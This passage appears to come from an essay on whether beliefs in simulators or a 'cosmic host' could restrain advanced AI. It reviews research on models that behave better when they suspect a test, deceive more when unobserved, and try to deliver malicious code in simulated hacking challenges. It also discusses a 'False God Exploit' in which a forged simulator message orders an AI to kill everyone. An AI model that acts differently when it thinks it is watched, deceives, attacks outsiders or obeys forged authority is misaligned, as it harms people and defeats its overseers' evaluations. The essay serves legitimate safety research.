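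Answers to a separate set of decision theory questions give some support to the first explanation. Under the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro moved 29 points towards treating its own choice as evidence about what similar agents choose, the assumption behind Oesterheld's correlated cooperation. Claude Opus 4.5 moved 12 points on the same questions but only 4 points towards the cosmic answers in the scenarios, so it could apparently adopt this reasoning without drawing the cosmic conclusion. But both models had just read a document that recommended such reasoning, and they may simply have followed it.

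It is also unclear whether Gemini registered the credence it was given. In two discussions with Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 under the 10 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly said that the text expressed a credence of about 90 percent. The other models quoted the actual words, but in one discussion Gemini never corrected itself and claimed they had hallucinated a more comfortable document. Attempts to reproduce the error a few weeks later failed, perhaps because Google had retired that version of the model.

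These choices show at most how a prompt changes a model's answers to multiple-choice questions about fictional worlds, not how much credence it gives to more powerful beings. Even its direct statements about such beings can change for unrelated reasons. *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs* (2026) altered the internal activity of three models so that they claimed to be conscious. The models then also expressed more belief in God and agreed more with all 13 survey items about the supernatural, while their scores on general reasoning tests did not change significantly.

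What a model says may also fail to predict what it does. When Järviniemi and colleagues re-created the hacking incident in simulation, they added up to 16 clarifications to the model's notes, such as that the developer was a real person. With enough clarifications, the model usually said when asked that an attack would harm someone real, but it still attacked in every run. The cosmic-host project has since added strategic games to test whether its prompts change behavior as well as answers.

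### False claims of higher authority

In the same project, two copies of Gemini 3 Pro discussed Bostrom's draft at length and identified a danger they called the "False God Exploit." If an AI defers to a cosmic host or a simulator, anyone who can pass for one can give it orders.

Ordinary suspicion may not protect an AI with this belief from forged messages. Suppose the AI receives a message in which a simulator orders it to kill everyone and threatens to end its existence if it refuses. It thinks there is a one in a million chance that a real simulator would send such a message, and a one in 1,000 chance that a human or a rival AI would forge one. The odds are then 1,000 to 1 that the message is a forgery. But an AI that loses only 10⁻¹⁰ by sparing humans does so because very small credences can influence it, and a credence of one in 1,000 in this threat would outweigh most of its other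 reasons. Forged messages can therefore remove the protection that tiny credences might give humans.

A policy of ignoring unverified orders would deter forgers, much as refusing to give in to threats deters blackmailers, but it would not stop a real simulator that intends to act regardless of the policy.

Under Habdank's authority limit, a message presented as coming from the optimizer may change the AI's credence in the doctrine but can never authorize an act that the AI would not otherwise take. He would test this with fabricated messages. The rule blocks direct orders, but a forger could use a message to make a rival doctrine seem more likely, and the AI, calculating as usual, might then favour an act it would previously have rejected. A stricter rule would prevent any such message from weakening the AI's protection of humans, even if the message changed the AI's credences, and would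 work just as well for an AI that knew nothing about Simulation Theology.

An AI could instead ask the sender to prove that it is the simulator. A real simulator could change a physical constant on request, which no forger within the simulation could do. But a forger that controlled the AI's instruments could make the constant appear to change. Even real proof would show only that the sender was powerful, not that it was good or was the being the AI meant to obey.

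### Test awareness

Habdank's main evidence that a belief could restrain an AI comes from models that suspect someone is testing them. In Anthropic's stress tests of 16 models, Claude misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deception, found that awareness of being evaluated caused models to take fewer covert actions.

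The effect is strong enough to interfere with safety testing. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried in 60 percent of runs, and the company's newer Opus 5.5 never did. But Mythos 5 considered that its alignment might be under test in only 2 percent of runs, while newer Anthropic models suspected this far more often. The researchers could not tell whether the newer models had better values or were better at recognizing tests.

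A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) looked for signs of this in the internal activity of six openly available models. Given one real conversation and one test question, a simple measurement at the layer where it worked best identified the test question more than 70 percent of the time in every model. Yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test questions gave no hint that it had recognized a test, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers did. Test questions also differ in style from ordinary conversation, so the measurement may have partly detected style.

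Being watched does not always change what a model does. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Grok's deception rate rose from zero under transparent punishment to 4.3 percent when punishment was anonymous, but DeepSeek's was zero throughout. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) reports that the share of models that admitted using a hint was 21.8 percent when they were told someone was observing their reasoning and 20.7 percent when they were not, a difference that could easily be chance. A belief in an all-seeing observer might therefore restrain some models but not others.

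Thinking that a world is simulated is also different from thinking that somebody is judging what happens in it. *Trilemma* (2026) classifies these separately, because some models notice that time advances only when they use a tool but never suspect that anyone built the situation for them. A model that suspects a test of its alignment expects disapproval if it does harm, but one that only thinks its victims are simulated may conclude that it can't harm them. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it still tried to deliver malicious code in 32 percent. Simulation Theology tries to avoid this problem by treating simulated humans as the most valuable thing in the world. An AI that accepted the simulation but not the value of the people in it could be more dangerous than one that had heard of neither idea.

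An AI's belief that humans are testing it differs from a belief in a more powerful being. Models have plentiful evidence that developers test AIs, and they know roughly what the testers want to see, but neither is true of simulators in another universe. Human testers may also be much weaker than the AI they test. And training may have taught models to behave well whenever a situation looks like a test, even if they have no belief about who is watching or what will happen next.

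An experiment could compare the two beliefs directly. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes 100 debates between AI agents that differed only in what the agents were told about who was observing them. In one condition, they were told that human researchers were observing. Researchers could add a condition in which the agents were told that the observer was a simulator. They could then reverse the simulator's stated preferences to see whether the agents followed its wishes or behaved better whenever the prompt mentioned an observer.

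### Texts addressed to future AIs

Some people have written directly to future AIs, hoping the texts will end up in training data. Chakrabarti (2025) revised a 2023 letter by James Miller and three co-authors that asks an advanced AI to spare humanity and the ecosystems it depends on. The letter suggests that the AI may be in a simulation designed to test its intentions, or that aliens may have received humanity's broadcasts and would notice if humans disappeared. It also mentions bargains with humans in other quantum branches, and says another group may have built an AI that protects humans and is hiding. It adds that the AI may one day create agents that become dangerous to it, and would then benefit from a norm against destroying one's creators.

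Chakrabarti expects the AI to already know these arguments and be able to refute them. The letter adds little evidence about more powerful beings, because humans who wanted to live would write it whether or not such beings existed. Its signatories promise to treat kindly any AI within their moral circle over which they have power, in a simulation or outside one. But this promise does not depend on the AI sparing humans, so unlike Matolcsi's ten planets, it gives the AI no reason to spare them.

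The letter could also influence an AI the way synthetic documents do, by becoming part of what it learns before it can weigh the arguments. But a single letter is very little training data. When Sutradhar and Roger trained small models on one narrow claim each, they used 10,000 documents per claim. Planting a general disposition to spare humanity would probably take far more, and an AI that later examined the texts could see who had written them and why.
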